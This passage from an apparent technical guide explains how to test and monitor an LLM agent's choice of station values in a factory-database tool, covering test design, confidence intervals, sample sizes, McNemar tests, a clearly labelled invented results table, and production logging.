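The ordinary questions should be a random sample of real requests, if the company has any. Anthropic calls "Find the cancellation request by Customer ID 45892" a weak test task, and prefers one that gives the customer's name and leaves the agent to work out what to look up. A question that already contains a permitted value is similarly weak, because the model only has to copy it. If the developer rewrites descriptions after seeing the failures, the final comparison should use questions the developer did not consult for the rewriting.

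Code should calculate the expected answers from the source tables rather than through the tool's own query. While building the factory system, Chethan found that a reversed mapping had put one station's quality data under another station. An agent that chose the right station would have received the wrong figures, and a test that took its answers from the same table would have missed the error. Chethan also found that the data pipeline silently dropped some records written around shift changes, so the "truly empty" cases also need checking against the source.

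Some questions, such as the one about Fox's spa treatment, have two defensible answers. The developer should decide before the test which answers to accept. Two people can label a sample independently to find the questions they disagree on.

### Running the cases

Each case should start in a new conversation so the model can't reuse a value from an earlier one, as Qwen3-32B apparently did in Chethan's experiment. But some faults, such as the invented keys in the Pi editing tool, appear only in long sessions, so a second run can begin every case with the same recorded history.

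The date should be fixed too. Fox's second agent was at first one day off on every date, probably because its default prompt gave the date in a different time zone. An error like that would produce empty results unrelated to the station parameter.

The test should use the same temperature as the product. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering it to reduce noise, because this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions. Repeating each question and averaging its scores is safer. In Miller's example, where difficulty varies evenly, two answers per question cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and more repeats can cut it by at most two thirds. The remaining variance comes from the choice of questions.

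Timeouts should be counted separately in each arm. Sigdel and Baral excluded 12 runs that timed out, all from the same debugging task. If one arm times out more often on hard questions, excluding those runs makes that arm look better than it is.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Fabricated value, first attempt | The model's first argument is not on the list |
| Fabricated value at the database | A query runs with a value that does not exist |
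| Wrong permitted value | A query runs with a listed value other than the right one |
| Call not made | The agent answers or gives up without a query |
| Clarifying question | The agent asks the user, counted separately for ambiguous and clear questions |
| False "no data" | The answer denies something that the database contains |
| Tokens and delay | Totals per question, with the first request for each new schema kept apart |

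The first two measures separate what the model does from what the system lets through. Code can count most of the others, but a false "no data" appears in the final answer, so a person or another model has to read that answer. Anthropic warns against checks that reject a correct answer over punctuation or wording.

The rates should be shares of all questions, not just of the calls made. Fox scored categories only when the agent called the tool. On that measure, gpt-4.1-mini did better with the described string (14 of 15, or 93%) than with the described enum (15 of 17, or 88%). Out of all 17 requests, it did better with the enum (88%) than with the string (82%).

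### How sure a count of zero is

If an arm chooses no wrong value in 72 calls, the 95% upper limit on its true error rate is 4.1%, because an arm with that rate would still get through 72 calls without an error 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of calls approximates this limit, giving 4.2% here. Showing that a rate is below 1% takes about 300 calls without an error.

| Method | 95% interval for 0 errors in 72 calls |
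|---|---|
| Usual formula (rate ± 1.96 standard errors) | 0% to 0% |
| Bayesian, with all rates equally likely beforehand | 0.03% to 4.9% |
| Exact (Clopper-Pearson) | 0% to 5.0% |
| Wilson | 0% to 5.1% |

The usual formula fails because it estimates the spread from the observed errors, and there were none. Miller recommends it for evaluations with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that it is too optimistic for small ones. In their simulations with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval. The Wilson interval takes one line of Python:

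```python
from scipy.stats import binomtest
binomtest(0, 72).proportion_ci(method="wilson")   # 0 to 0.051
```

This uncertainty applies to values that are permitted but wrong in every arm, and to fabricated values where the enum is only a hint. For fabricated values in the arms that enforce the enum, the test only has to confirm that enforcement is on.

### How many questions a comparison needs

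Suppose a developer hopes that descriptions will cut wrong permitted values from 10% to 5%. The test should have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of that size (its power), and at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. If each arm gets different questions, the formula in Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, gives the number per arm:

```
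n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.075 × 0.925) + 0.842 × √(0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95)]² / 0.05²
  ≈ 435
```

Here 0.075 is the average of the two error rates, and 1.96 and 0.842 correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. The two arms would need 870 questions in total. Detecting a difference half as large would take roughly four times as many.

It is better to give both arms the same questions. Only the questions on which exactly one arm is wrong then provide evidence about which arm is better. If d is the share of such questions, the usual formula for paired results, which medical researchers used to compare two screening tests in *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*, gives:

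```
n = [1.96 × √d + 0.842 × √(d − 0.05²)]² / 0.05²
```

| d | Questions needed, each put to both arms |
|---|---|
| 5% | 155 |
| 8% | 249 |
| 10% | 312 |
| 14% | 438 |

With error rates of 10% and 5%, d is lowest, at 5%, when the worse arm also gets wrong every question that the better arm gets wrong. If the two arms' errors are unrelated, d is 14%. Pairing then saves no runs, but the developer has to write only 438 questions instead of 870. The true d is probably between 5% and 14%, because some questions are hard in either arm. A pilot with 50 to 100 questions gives a rough estimate of it.

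Rephrasings of a question aren't independent, because a model that doesn't connect "gluing" with bonding will probably fail on several similar wordings. Miller found that treating related questions as independent made the standard error up to three times too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* avoids this by resampling whole questions together with all their paraphrases. A simpler use of the rephrasings is to count how many of the 40 questions lead the model to pick the same station in every wording.

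### Testing a difference

McNemar's test is the standard method for paired yes-or-no results. It excludes questions that both arms get right or both get wrong, and tests whether the rest split more unevenly between the arms than coin tosses would. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found that the exact version is too cautious. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value.

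Fox's results show that 17 questions can settle little. gpt-5.3-codex got 15 categories right with the described string and 13 with the bare enum. Fisher's exact test, which treats the two sets of answers as independent, gives p ≈ 0.66. Even if the two versions had differed on only two questions, both in favour of the string, the exact McNemar p-value would be 0.5 and the mid-p value 0.25.

Seven arms make 21 pairs, and some will differ by chance. The developer should choose the important comparisons in advance, such as the three listed earlier, and correct for their number. Holm's method compares the smallest of three p-values with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the last with 0.05, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Planning for the strictest threshold raises the number of questions needed from the 249 in the table to 333. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a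 free Python library that provides this correction, Wilson intervals, the exact McNemar test and resampling by group.

### An invented result

**All the numbers in this table are invented.** They show what a developer might find with 300 ordinary questions and 60 about missing stations.

| Arm | Fabricated, first attempt | Fabricated, at the database | Wrong permitted value | Correct | Missing station: another station's figures (of 60) | Median seconds |
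|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free string | 141 | 141 | 3 | 150 | 2 | 2.1 |
| Described string | 18 | 18 | 12 | 264 | 6 | 2.1 |
| Enum as a hint | 9 | 9 | 14 | 271 | 8 | 2.2 |
| Enforced enum | 0 | 0 | 21 | 273 | 31 | 2.2 |
| Enforced enum with descriptions | 0 | 0 | 8 | 286 | 9 | 2.4 |
| Free string with validation | 141 | 0 | 15 | 276 | 16 | 3.3 |
| Lookup tool | 2 | 0 | 10 | 281 | 4 | 4.0 |

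The remaining ordinary questions in each row ended without a query.

Showing the list cuts fabrication from 141 cases to 18. Enforcement removes the last 9, but it adds only 2 correct answers, and wrong permitted values rise from 14 to 21. The evidence for that rise is weak. If 9 questions were wrong only with enforcement and 2 only without it, the mid-p value would be 0.039 and the exact p-value 0.065. The evidence of harm is much clearer for missing stations, where enforcement forces the model to choose a permitted value and there are 31 misleading answers, against 8 without it.

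The test contains far more missing stations than real traffic would, so the developer has to reweight the results. If 5% of real requests name a missing station and the rest are ordinary, 1,000 requests would produce these numbers of answers about the wrong station:

| Arm | Ordinary requests (950) | Missing stations (50) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enum as a hint | 44 | 7 | 51 |
| Enforced enum | 67 | 26 | 92 |
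| Enforced enum with descriptions | 25 | 8 | 33 |
| Lookup tool | 32 | 3 | 35 |

Enforcing the bare list prevents about 29 fabricated queries on the ordinary requests but adds 41 answers about the wrong station. A simple check in code could catch the fabricated queries but not the wrong-station answers. The developer should therefore not use the bare enforced enum, even though it produces no fabricated values and slightly more correct answers than the hint.

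The enforced enum with descriptions is the best choice here. It produces 8 wrong values on ordinary questions, compared with 21 for the enforced enum without descriptions. If 16 questions improved and 3 got worse, the mid-p value is 0.003. The true error rate with descriptions could still be from 1.4% to 5.2% on such questions. Before accepting a drawback of strict mode, such as a long compilation delay, the developer could also test the same descriptions with strict mode off and check the values in code.

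The lookup tool does about as well but takes almost twice as long. The small difference in errors doesn't prove that the two are equally good. To show that, the developer would have to set the largest acceptable difference before the test, then check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit.

### What to log in production

A test covers one model version and one set of questions. To catch the same errors later, the application can store a record like this for each query:

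```json
{
  "station_as_asked": "painting",
  "first_value": "assembly",
  "rejected_values": [],
  "station_queried": "S6",
  "rows": 12,
  "strict": true,
  "list_version": "2026-12-01",
  "model_version": "example-model-3",
  "seconds": 2.3
}
```

It should also keep the question and the final answer, subject to the company's privacy rules. Several patterns in these records point to a specific fault:

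| Pattern | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| An empty result for a value that isn't in the table | A fabricated value got past the check |
| A rejected value that is in the live table | The list is out of date |
| More empty results than usual for valid values | Missing data, or an error in another filter |
| `station_as_asked` doesn't resemble the station queried | A wrong permitted value |
| `strict` is false in the provider's response | The enum has become a hint |
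| A sudden rise in "not_listed" | A new station, or a change in the model |

Under strict mode, an outdated list causes no rejections, so a scheduled job should also compare the schema with the live table.

Many values that are permitted but wrong will match none of these patterns, so a person should review a random sample of successful calls. If 50 calls contain no mistakes, the true error rate could still be about 6%, so the reviews need to accumulate over several weeks. Users' corrections, such as "no, I meant riveting", also help, but they miss errors that users don't notice.

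Reading the logs can also reveal errors that no schema check would catch. When Anthropic launched Claude's web search tool, it found that the model was needlessly adding "2025" to its searches, which were still valid strings but returned worse results. Anthropic fixed this by improving the tool's description.

The developer can also run about 50 fixed questions with known answers every day, and run the full test whenever the model, tool descriptions or provider's settings change.
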